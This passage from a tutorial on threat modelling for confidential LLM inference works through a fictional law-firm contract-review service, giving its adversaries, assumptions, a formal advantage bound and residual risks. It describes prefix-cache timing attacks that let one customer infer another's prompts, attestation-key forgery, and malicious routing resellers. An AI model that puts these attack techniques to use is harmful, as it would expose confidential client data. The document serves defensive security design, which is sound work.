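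The number of accounts matters as much as the number of requests. Twenty accounts raise the limit to 1, so the operator also needs a way to stop one person from opening twenty.

### A measured attack rate

Where no proof is available, authors can attack their own system and report how often they succeed. "With the defence enabled, the attack fails" omits the attacker, the number of attempts and the rate of lucky guesses. A statement with all three might say:

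> "We gave the attacker our source code and settings. Our strongest attack, which we designed against this defence, picked the right client from a list of 50 in 36 of 1,600 trials, or 2.3% (95% interval 1.6% to 3.1%). Guessing would succeed 2% of the time. Each trial allowed 1,000 requests."

Measuring the whole attack also avoids the problem of adding up tiny gaps, because each trial already includes all 1,000 requests.

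A threat model must assume that the attacker knows the defence. Carlini and colleagues see no justification for studying attackers who are unaware of it, since stopping them is the bare minimum. Carlini co-wrote an earlier paper that tested such an attacker, but only to show that some defences failed even then. Its authors now ask others not to cite it to justify studying unaware attackers.

Ordinary testing is a poor substitute for a deliberate attack. If a system fails on one in a billion random inputs, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure, but an attacker who understands the system may find a failing input directly.

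Reporting both a measured attack rate and a proven limit tells reviewers how much room remains for undiscovered attacks. The measurement shows that an attacker can do at least that well, and the proof rules out any attacker within the threat model doing better than the limit. If an experiment finds an advantage of 0.01 and the proof gives a limit of 0.05, an undiscovered attack could have an advantage of up to 0.05.

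### What reviewers look for

For all four kinds of statement, reviewers can ask what observation would prove the claim false. Carlini and colleagues warn that claims about a defence without a threat model are often either impossible to refute or trivially easy to refute. For example, an attacker with no limits could alter the model's weights in memory, which would defeat almost any defence but reveal little.

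The experiments should match the stated adversary. If the threat model allows a customer to open several accounts but the tests use only one, the tests support a weaker claim than the paper makes.

In attack papers too, reviewers expect authors to test the attack against defenders who know about it and adapt to it before claiming that it is hard to counter. *ResearchStudio-Idea* (2026), a toolkit that draws its advice on research ideas from the outcomes of machine-learning conferences, lists this expectation. For the indirect cache attack, the defender would be an operator who responds by changing the order in which requests run.

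The same list covers assumptions. Authors should show which real settings satisfy a new assumption and give evidence that the resulting bound is not loose. They should not introduce an assumption merely because the proof needs it. Security reviewers may weigh these points differently from machine-learning reviewers, but an assumption made for convenience is at least as serious a problem in security, because attackers look for assumptions that fail.

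*Research Methodologies for Cybersecurity in Enterprise Environments* (Le, 2026) recommends reporting the conditions under which a result would not hold. One of its examples is network intrusion detection, where one study ranked random forest above two kinds of neural network, with 99.9% accuracy against 98%, while other careful studies ranked different neural networks first. Le concludes that differences in how the researchers ran their tests probably explain the contradiction. A cache-timing result reported without the server load is open to the same doubt.

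### How often papers fall short

Surveys suggest that weak threat models are common, although the figures depend heavily on what the surveyors counted. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) examined 30 papers, published at four leading security conferences, that used machine learning for tasks such as detecting malware. They looked for ten pitfalls and found at least three in every paper. More than half had a threat model that was at least partly inappropriate.

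The category covers papers that ignored attacks on the learning system itself, such as poisoning its training data, and the 30 papers were chosen examples, not a random sample. The result therefore does not show that half of all security papers misdescribe their attacker. Arp and colleagues asked the papers' authors for their views, and the 49 of 135 who replied agreed with the findings 63% of the time on average.

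Two later surveys cover work closer to inference. *Practice Makes (Im)Perfect* (Fayolle, De Almeida Braga et al., 2026) reviews 83 papers from 2014 to 2024 on hardware side channels. *Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse et al., 2025) reviews 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 on the security of language models or their use in security.

| Survey | Problem counted | Share of applicable papers |
|---|---|---|
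| Arp and colleagues | Threat model ignores attacks on the learning system, at least in part | More than 50% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Changes in what the attacker needs go fully or partly unstated | 10.1% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Tests only in highly controlled or simplified conditions | 16.9% |
| Fayolle and colleagues | Unfair comparison with earlier attacks | 67.3% |
| Evertz and colleagues | At least one of nine pitfalls, none of them about threat models | 100% |

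The 67.3% matters for threat models because most of those papers compare their results with raw numbers from work with different settings, hardware or attackers. An attack that needs administrator rights may look better than one that needs only an account just because its attacker starts with more access.

Two of the pitfalls Evertz and colleagues identify affect any measured attack rate for inference. Some papers draw conclusions about large commercial models from tests on small ones. Others don't state the exact model version or how its operator quantised it. Evertz and colleagues found in their experiments that both can change how well a model resists attack.

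Authors also seldom admit these weaknesses. The papers that Arp and colleagues surveyed discussed only 22% of the pitfalls found in them, and those that Evertz and colleagues surveyed discussed 15.7%. The two surveys covered different sets of pitfalls, so the difference doesn't show that authors are becoming less candid. Admitting a weakness takes little effort, and Arp and colleagues did not count a pitfall against a paper that had narrowed its claims to allow for it. A residual-risk statement should narrow a paper's claims in the same way.

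### Publishing the threat model

Reviewers see a paper's threat model, but customers of a commercial service often see none. In *Publish Your Threat Models!*, Kohnfelder and Shostack (2025) argue that vendors should release theirs. Customers mean different things by "secure", and a published model lets them check before buying whether it covers the threats they care about. Engineers who build on the product can see which attacks it handles and which need another layer of defence. Without a published model, customers have to reconstruct the designers' reasoning or guess. With one, the law firm could look up whether its provider treats other customers as adversaries.

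The usual objection to publishing a threat model is that it gives attackers a roadmap. Kohnfelder and Shostack reply that if disclosure would help an attacker, the product probably has a real vulnerability, which the vendor should fix rather than hide. They point out that secrecy did not protect Iran's nuclear facility at Natanz from the Stuxnet malware. Their reply works well for a system's design but less well for flaws in its code, which attackers can exploit within hours of an advisory, as they did with LMDeploy. A vendor therefore has good reason to keep such flaws out of public documents until a fix is available.

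Publication also lets outsiders find mistakes. Kohnfelder and Shostack cite Meta's description of its private AI processing for WhatsApp as an example of good practice. Because the description was public, Sardar and colleagues could include Meta's design in their study of relay attacks, a problem that Trail of Bits had missed in its commissioned review. An attacker could have read the same specification, but a flaw in a protocol used by many companies was unlikely to stay hidden for long.

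Kohnfelder and Shostack recommend that vendors remove employees' names, links to internal systems and trade secrets from a threat model before publishing it, then add back any context that readers lose as a result. They advise against cutting threats that the product already handles, because readers would wonder whether the designers had considered them. As an absurd extreme, they imagine a published threat model with a single sentence declaring that the vendor has fully mitigated every threat it found. The published threat model for an inference service should omit the salts and keys but state that the service uses salting and which boundary the salting protects.

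Their evidence comes from examples, some of which Shostack helped to write, and they acknowledge that they did no formal survey, so it is unclear how much publication improves security or how often it helps attackers. They hope researchers will eventually measure both the effects and costs.

Kohnfelder and Shostack describe the EU's Cyber Resilience Act as tantamount to requiring manufacturers to publish threat models from late 2027, because their technical documentation must include a risk assessment. This seems too strong, since manufacturers keep that documentation for regulators. A separate provision comes closer to requiring disclosure of residual risk, because the information accompanying a product must describe foreseeable uses and misuses that could create significant cybersecurity risks. The Act covers products, so it may not apply to a purely hosted inference service.

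A published threat model also needs a schedule for review and a date, because customers can't spot an outdated version without one. Kohnfelder and Shostack suggest revising the model when the design changes, after a security incident, or when a new kind of attack succeeds against someone else's product. An operator whose threat model relied on P-256 in October 2026 needed to revise it by December.

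## A worked threat model for one inference service

This example uses a fictional service that reviews contracts for 300 law firms. Its edge proxy only relays traffic, and TLS ends in an attested gateway. Prefill and decode run on separate machines, the firms share a prefix cache, and the service streams its answers. The indented text and the tables show the threat model as it might appear in a paper, and the paragraphs between them comment on it. Numbers without a named source are invented.

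### Components and boundaries

Each firm installs our client program, which sends requests over TLS through a content-delivery company's edge proxy. The proxy forwards the encrypted bytes and holds no decryption key. TLS ends in our gateway, which checks the API key, tokenises the prompt and sends the tokens to one of eight prefill machines. That machine computes the KV state and passes it to one of eight decode machines, which writes the answer. From the moment its request arrives, the firm receives one 1,000-byte record every 100 milliseconds, with padding where there is no text. The gateway and all 16 GPU machines run in TEEs and check one another's attestation evidence before exchanging text. Prefill machines keep KV state for an hour. All firms share the state for our instructions and for a library of 400 contract templates. From the first token of a firm's own text, the cache labels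 depend on a salt that the firm's client chooses and sends inside the encrypted request. The trust boundaries lie between (1) the client program and the gateway, across the internet and the edge proxy; (2) the gateway and the prefill machines; (3) the prefill and decode machines; (4) one firm and another, in the cache, the queue and the batch; (5) the software in each TEE and the host beneath it; and (6) each server and the room it stands in.

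The content-delivery company relays traffic without decrypting it, which keeps the company out of the trusted computing base but prevents it from filtering attacks by their content. The gateway in this service does decrypt traffic, so it has to be attested. The gateway in *OpenPcc* never holds session keys and could safely be an ordinary machine. The paper's design and security analysis describe it as an attested virtual machine, but it ran unprotected in the experiments. A component list should therefore state who checks each machine's attestation evidence.

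Attesting the gateway does not determine where it sends requests. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* (2026) points out that a useful gateway cannot fix every routing choice in one measured image. In this service, the routing table stays outside the measurement, so the operator can steer a firm's requests to any machine that passes the evidence check.

Addagada's KVGov derives each customer's salt from a server secret and the customer's identity. This works if the operator is honest, but in this service the operator could issue itself a new API key for the lawyer's firm, automatically receive the firm's salt, and test guesses about the firm's contracts by timing the cache. A salt chosen by the client prevents this attack. The engine also has to start salting partway through a prompt, which vLLM does not yet support, so the service needs its own patch, which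 becomes part of the trusted computing base.

### Assets and goals

We protect prompts and answers (counting KV state as prompt text), API keys and salts, the correctness of answers, and availability. The model's weights are public, so we do not protect their secrecy. Secrecy means that the adversary cannot tell which of two texts a firm sent or received, beyond what our leakage function lists. Integrity means that the published model computed each answer from the firm's own complete prompt, and that the client detects an answer that stops early. Account security means that only the firm can use its account. Availability means that each firm gets answers within a minute.

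Secrecy here means that the adversary cannot tell two texts apart, which is stricter than preventing reconstruction. Addagada counts an attack as successful only if it recovers the victim's whole prompt exactly. By that definition, a rival's attack fails even if it confirms the name of the lawyer's client with one request.

The integrity goal is deliberately modest. A stricter goal would require the same answer the model would give if it served only the lawyer. Sun and Xiao note that vLLM 0.26 lacks the GPU code needed to make an answer independent of the other requests in its batch, so those requests can change its wording slightly.

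### Six adversaries

| Adversary | Can | Cannot | Already knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive network | Record every packet on any link, including those inside the data centre | Change traffic | Our source code and settings; what traffic looks like for known answers |
| Active network, including the edge proxy's owner | Also drop, delay, redirect and replay packets; break open chips it owns | Touch our servers; break the cryptography | The same |
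| Customer | Hold 20 accounts; from each, send up to 60 + 40*t* requests in any *t* hours; time its own answers | Read others' traffic or memory; use another firm's key or salt | The template library; a shortlist of 50 possible clients |
| Compromised serving process | Run code in the engine on one GPU machine | Read the memory of the gateway or of other machines | Everything the engine on that machine handles |
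| Operator with root | Control hosts, hypervisors and routing; issue API keys; obtain certificates for our name | Read TEE memory directly; sign with a chip's attestation key | Who each firm is, when it works and what it pays |
| Person with physical access | Attach hardware to one of our servers or remove it | Change the public log of software releases | The server's design |

The customer's limit combines a burst with a steady rate, which is the form Sun and Xiao use. It allows 1,020 requests a day per account, or 20,400 across 20 accounts. This does not prevent cache probing, because their indirect attack needs only 20 to 176 requests to test for one text on a busy server, and four on an idle one. The limit still matters because a bound on the adversary's total advantage must be stated for a total number of requests. Distance from the data centre does not protect the service either. In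 *The Illusion of Local Privacy*, cache hits and misses remained perfectly distinguishable over a real long-distance connection with an average round trip of 78 milliseconds.

Breaking open a chip appears in two rows because an attacker can also do it at home. As Sakurai assumes, a key taken from the attacker's own server is enough to forge evidence, so an attacker working at home counts as a network adversary. The client guards against this by accepting only chips on a signed list. The company that owns the data-centre building signs the list, because the operator is an adversary and must not sign it.

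### What the service claims

> *Claimed* means the goal holds if our cryptographic and timing assumptions hold. *Conditional* means it also depends on hardware, software or people behaving as we assume. *Not claimed* means we offer no protection.

| Adversary | Secrecy | Integrity | Accounts | Availability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passive network | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed |
| Active network | Conditional | Conditional | Conditional | Not claimed |
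| Customer | Claimed | Claimed | Claimed | Conditional |
| Compromised serving process | Not claimed | Not claimed | Claimed | Not claimed |
| Operator with root | Conditional | Conditional | Not claimed | Not claimed |
| Person with physical access | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed | Not claimed |

A compromised engine can read and alter everything on its machine, but it never receives an API key, because the gateway removes the key before passing the tokens on. The customer's availability cell depends on quotas and fair queueing, which the operator has to configure.

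The gateway uses an oblivious tokeniser, like Lee and colleagues' OTRO, which hides its memory accesses from the host. With an ordinary tokeniser, the entry for secrecy against the operator would be "not claimed" instead of "conditional".

### Assumptions

> 1. Nobody who records our traffic can break both X25519 and ML-KEM-768 within ten years.
> 2. Nobody can currently forge the signatures on certificates or on attestation evidence.
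> 3. Nobody can find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash.
> 4. The processors and GPUs prevent the host from reading TEE memory or the links between chips in one machine.
> 5. The attestation keys of listed chips stay secret.
> 6. The gateway generates its TLS identity key inside the TEE and never exports it. Its TLS software is correct and measured, and only measured software can request evidence.
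> 7. Our published software does what its reviewers report, and we install security fixes within 12 hours.
> 8. The engine's step time depends on the number and length of the requests in the step, not on their words.

Assumption 2 is the weakest. Intel's evidence has relied on P-256 signatures, and in December 2026 there are good reasons to doubt P-256. A service that claimed secrecy against governments could not make this assumption today.

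Assumption 4 covers less than its wording might suggest. According to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026), Intel's and NVIDIA's protections encrypt data on the processor, on its link to the GPU, in GPU memory and on NVIDIA's links between GPUs. They don't cover the network between the prefill and decode machines, so the machines encrypt KV transfers themselves.

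Assumption 6 comes from *Remote Attestation with Exported Authenticators* (Sardar, Fossati and colleagues, 2026), which proposes a protocol for attestation after the handshake and lists what the platform has to guarantee for the protocol to work. The paper also warns that a resumed connection might skip attestation, so this service turns resumption off.

The two promises in assumption 7 conflict. Every fix changes the software's hash, so a client has to accept a new release within hours, before outsiders have had time to read it. The service could let one reviewer approve emergency releases, which would make that reviewer part of the trusted computing base.

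Assumption 8 restricts the choice of model. Sun and Xiao exclude mixture-of-experts models from their theorems because, in these models, the words of a prompt determine which parts of the network process it.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic separate systemic risks, which come from components a service relies on, from introduced risks, which come from how the service uses them. Assumptions 4 and 5 mostly involve systemic risks, and if either fails, only the chip makers can fix the problem. The operator is responsible for assumptions 6 and 7.

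### The formal claim

For each request, the leakage function *L* gives the firm's internet address, the time, any library template used, the number of tokens in the prompt, the number of those tokens the prefill machine had to compute, the number of tokens in the answer, and the duration of the stream rounded up to the next five seconds. Let *D*₀ and *D*₁ be two possible days of work by one firm for which *L* has the same distribution, and let an adversary control every network link and hold 20 accounts within their limits. Then one of the following is true: (E1) someone holds both a certificate for our name and the attestation key of a listed chip; (E2) our published software does something with the text that its reviewers missed; or (B) the adversary's advantage in telling *D*₀ from *D*₁ is at most 2(ε_auth + *n*ε_TLS + *m*ε_link + ε_hash + ε_time).

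The five terms stand for these events: a client or machine accepts a false endpoint although E1 has not happened, an attacker breaks one of the day's *n* outside connections, an attacker breaks one of the day's *m* internal connections, two cache labels collide, and timing reveals more than *L* lists.

*L* includes exact token counts, even though the stream's length is rounded to five seconds, because the adversary also sees internal links, where the size of a KV transfer gives the number of tokens. Rounding still helps against someone who sees only the lawyer's Wi-Fi, but it does not strengthen this claim. When two boundaries leak the same fact with different precision, the more precise leak belongs in *L*.

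The claim also leaves some information unprotected. If two lawyers at the firm open the same contract within an hour, the second request needs less computation, so *L* differs from what it would be if they had opened different contracts. The claim therefore doesn't cover whether they are working on the same contract. It also doesn't cover whether an answer was alarming if the lawyer asks a follow-up question only in that case, because the extra request appears in *L*.

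E1 is weaker against an operator with root, because the operator can always obtain a certificate for its own service and needs only the attestation key. The claim also needs a further exception, (E3) that the host learns text from a TEE it runs, and a rule that each firm keeps its salts on its own computers.

### Residual risk

| Channel | Condition | Size | Who bears it | What would change the judgement |
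|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lengths and times of requests | Someone taps a link or shares the machines | Exact token counts at worst | The firm | Dedicated machines, or prompts padded to a fixed length |
| Reuse of a firm's own documents | Someone watching the stream knows how long the answer was | Advantage of about 0.06 per request; exact on an internal link | Lawyers working on the same deal | Separate salts for each deal |
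| Shared templates | A rival holds an account | One request can show that some firm used a template within the hour | Firms with unusual deals | Salting the rarer templates |
| Other timing between firms | A rival holds an account | Unknown; our target for ε_time is 0.02 a day | Every firm | Any attack that beats the target |
| Flaw in the engine | Someone runs code on a GPU machine | All text on the machine, from up to an hour before the break-in until discovery | Firms whose requests go there | An engine that handles only ciphertext |
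| Forged evidence | Someone can break P-256 and has a certificate for our name | Potentially every prompt; likelihood unknown | Firms whose clients interest a government | Post-quantum evidence, or publication of the undisclosed flaws |
| Device on the memory bus | One of 12 people with access to the hall cooperates | All text on the server, and possibly false evidence in its name | The firms served there, then all firms until the list drops the chip | Memory encryption that never repeats a ciphertext |

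*DICOMPUTE* (2026), a framework for spreading inference over many providers' machines, also includes a table of residual risks. For an attested machine, the table lists "Attestation, side channels, platform trust". Those are the right topics, but a law firm can't tell from them what could go wrong, who would be harmed, or how badly.

The figure of 0.06 comes from a short calculation. Sun and Xiao report that a cache hit of 4,096 tokens saves about 300 milliseconds on one type of GPU. Suppose an observer knows that the lawyer's answer had 400 tokens and roughly how long the engine takes for each. A hit ends the stream 0.3 seconds earlier, and the rounded length changes only if one of the five-second marks falls within that gap, which happens in

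0.3/5 = 6%

of cases. Over 50 such requests, there is about a 95% chance that at least one reveals the answer. Without rounding, the stream would be three records shorter after a hit, and nearly every request would reveal it.

The risk in the engine row is worse than an even split over eight machines suggests, because a cache-aware router keeps sending one firm's documents to the same prefill machine. An intruder on that machine gets nearly everything from a few firms instead of a little from all of them.

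### Adding the bounds

The sum in the formal claim comes from changing the service step by step until the adversary's view depends only on *L*.

1. Start with the real service on day *D*₀.
2. Stop the run if anyone accepts a false endpoint. This changes the adversary's view by at most ε_auth.
3. Replace the contents of each outside connection with zeros of the same length, at a cost of ε_TLS each.
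4. Do the same on the internal links, at ε_link each.
5. Make sure that no two cache labels collide, at a cost of ε_hash.
6. Replace the timing of every packet with timing that a program generates from *L* alone, at a cost of ε_time.

After step 6, the attacker's view is the same for *D*₀ and *D*₁ because *L* is the same for both. Undoing the steps for *D*₁ adds the same amount to the bound again, which explains the factor of 2.

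With a trillion cached blocks, ε_hash is below 2^−177 if SHA-256 behaves like a random function. The connection terms stay symbolic because they depend on which attacks on the key exchange one considers feasible. If they are negligible and ε_time meets its target of 0.02, the limit is 0.04 a day.

Sun and Xiao's argument converts such a limit into a chance of guessing. If the best guess without any attack is right with probability μ, and the advantage between any two candidates is at most *T*, the adversary guesses correctly with probability at most

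μ + (1 − μ)*T*.

A rival with a shortlist of 50 equally likely clients starts with a 2% chance of naming the right one. Under this claim, that chance is at most 5.9% after one day and at most 41% after ten days of work on the same contract. After 25 days the limit reaches 100%, so the claim no longer restricts the rival's chance. The calculation assumes that all 50 names split into the same number of tokens, since otherwise the prompt's length would narrow the list.

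#### When two channels share an observable

Steps 2 to 6 add up because each one limits the change in everything the adversary sees. An earlier draft of the claim might have split ε_time into two terms, one for what the first token's timing reveals and one for what the gaps between later tokens reveal. Those terms could not simply be added. Suppose, artificially, that the stream behaved as follows:

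| | The answer is "sign" | The answer is "don't sign" |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt in the cache, early first token | Even gaps | Bursts |
| Prompt not in the cache, late first token | Bursts | Even gaps |

If the prompt is in the cache half the time, an observer learns nothing about the answer from the first token's timing alone or from the gaps between tokens alone. Each channel has an advantage of 0, so the sum is 0. But an observer who sees both always knows the answer, so the true advantage is 1.

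The gaps between tokens in the lawyer's stream depend on both the words of the answer and other customers' cache hits. Sun and Xiao watched 16 answers that were already in progress when another request hit the cache. The next six tokens of each answer arrived 8 to 279 milliseconds sooner, depending on the length of the hit. Anyone who knows either the words or the cache hits can therefore partly subtract their effect on the gaps to find the other.

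The correct sum limits the gaps *given* the first token's time:

Adv(both) ≤ Adv(first token) + max Adv(gaps, once the first token's time is known).

In their proof for Mirage, Yan and Zhang assume the second term is zero, meaning that once an observer knows when the first token arrived, the gaps give no further information about whether the prompt hit the cache. They say that an experiment could refute this assumption, and that their guarantee weakens if it is false. In this service, the fixed schedule of records should hide most gaps, and the threat model keeps a single ε_time for all timing.

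A fixed schedule does not make ε_time zero, because timers are imperfect. In one of Sun and Xiao's small experiments with timed GPU steps, release times drifted by about 10 microseconds depending on how long the GPU had been idle. This drift revealed cache state with an advantage of 0.19 to 0.57 in several settings. Network delays would hide it from most observers, but perhaps not from one inside the data centre.

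#### When a condition has no probability

One could try to fold the exceptions into the sum as well:

Adv ≤ 2(ε_auth + … + ε_time) + Pr[E1] + Pr[E2].

The formula is correct, but nobody can estimate its last two terms. There is no data on how often someone steals the attestation key of a guarded server, and E2 concerns code that reviewers have already read. Omitting the terms would implicitly set them to zero. The claim therefore lists the exceptions and gives a number only for runs in which none has occurred.

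Invented probabilities are most misleading when an author multiplies them, because the failures may share a cause. Sakurai's attacker, for example, needs only one device on the memory bus of an Intel server to read the server's memory and extract the key that identifies the server. Suppose a draft assumes a 1% chance that someone defeats the TEE's memory protection and a 1% chance that someone defeats the identity check. Multiplying them gives a 1 in 10,000 chance of both, but if one event causes both failures, the chance is still 1%.

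### Trusting the operator

Now suppose that the firms decide to trust the operator, and the operator saves money by switching off the TEEs and attestation.

| Part of the model | Operator distrusted | Operator trusted |
|---|---|---|
| Active network adversary, secrecy | An outsider needs a certificate and a listed chip's key | A certificate is enough |
| Operator with root, secrecy | Conditional | Becomes "intruder with an administrator's password": not claimed |
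| Assumptions 4 to 6 | Needed | Dropped, except that the TLS key must stay secret |
| Origin of the salt | The firm's client | The gateway may choose it |
| Forged evidence | Residual risk | Gone |
| Logs, backups and support staff | Outside the TEE, so they hold no text | New residual risk, with a size that depends on what the operator keeps |

The rows for the passive observer and the customer stay the same, as do the timing term in the bound and the leaks through length, templates and shared timing. Exception E1 shrinks to "someone holds a certificate for our name", and a new exception covers anyone with administrator rights.

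Trusting the operator makes the service weaker against outsiders, because a thief with the gateway's certificate key no longer has to get past the chip list. The row for the operator with root still has to stay, because an intruder who steals an administrator's password has the same powers and isn't bound by the law firm's contract with the operator.

In return, the operator can investigate misuse and debug failures normally, and the content-delivery company could filter attacks if the firms trusted it too. Whether this exchange is sensible depends on the operator. *Evidence-Bound Gateway-Path Provenance for Third-Party LLM Inference* cites a study of 428 commodity services that route requests to models. Some inserted malicious code into the answers, others used login details that the researchers had planted, and one moved money out of a researcher's wallet. A firm that buys through such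 a reseller has to trust the reseller too.

### Three sentences from a draft

> "Remote attestation proves that the gateway does not retain prompts."

Attestation identifies the program but, as *The Provenance-Privacy Paradox* (2026) notes of Apple's service, doesn't establish what that program does with private data. The sentence needs the people who read the code, and it also has to admit that the cache retains something:

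> "Attestation shows that the gateway and GPU machines run release 4.2, whose hashes are in our public log. Two outside firms rebuilt that release and read its source. The only code they found that keeps prompt data after the answer is the prefix cache, which keeps it for an hour."

A claim about the cache had a different fault:

> "Our salting eliminates timing leakage between customers, with an attack success rate of 0%."

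"Eliminates" contradicted two rows of the residual-risk table, and the sentence left out the details that any measured rate needs. The repair gives the test and what it left out:

> "We gave the attacker our source code, 20 accounts and a quiet server. In each of 1,600 trials, it had to say whether another firm had sent a given 1,024-token contract within the past hour. Its advantage was 0.01 (95% interval −0.04 to 0.06). We did not test the shared templates, whose use any customer can detect."

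The last sentence treated two defences as independent:

> "An attacker would have to defeat both the hardware isolation and the chip list, so a breach is extremely unlikely."

One device could defeat both, and nobody knows how likely that is. The repair describes the event and who could cause it:

> "Someone who attaches a device to a listed server can read its memory and may extract its attestation key. With that key and a certificate for our name, they could impersonate the service from anywhere until the building's owner removes the chip from the list. Twelve people can enter the server hall, and we do not estimate the probability that one of them does this."
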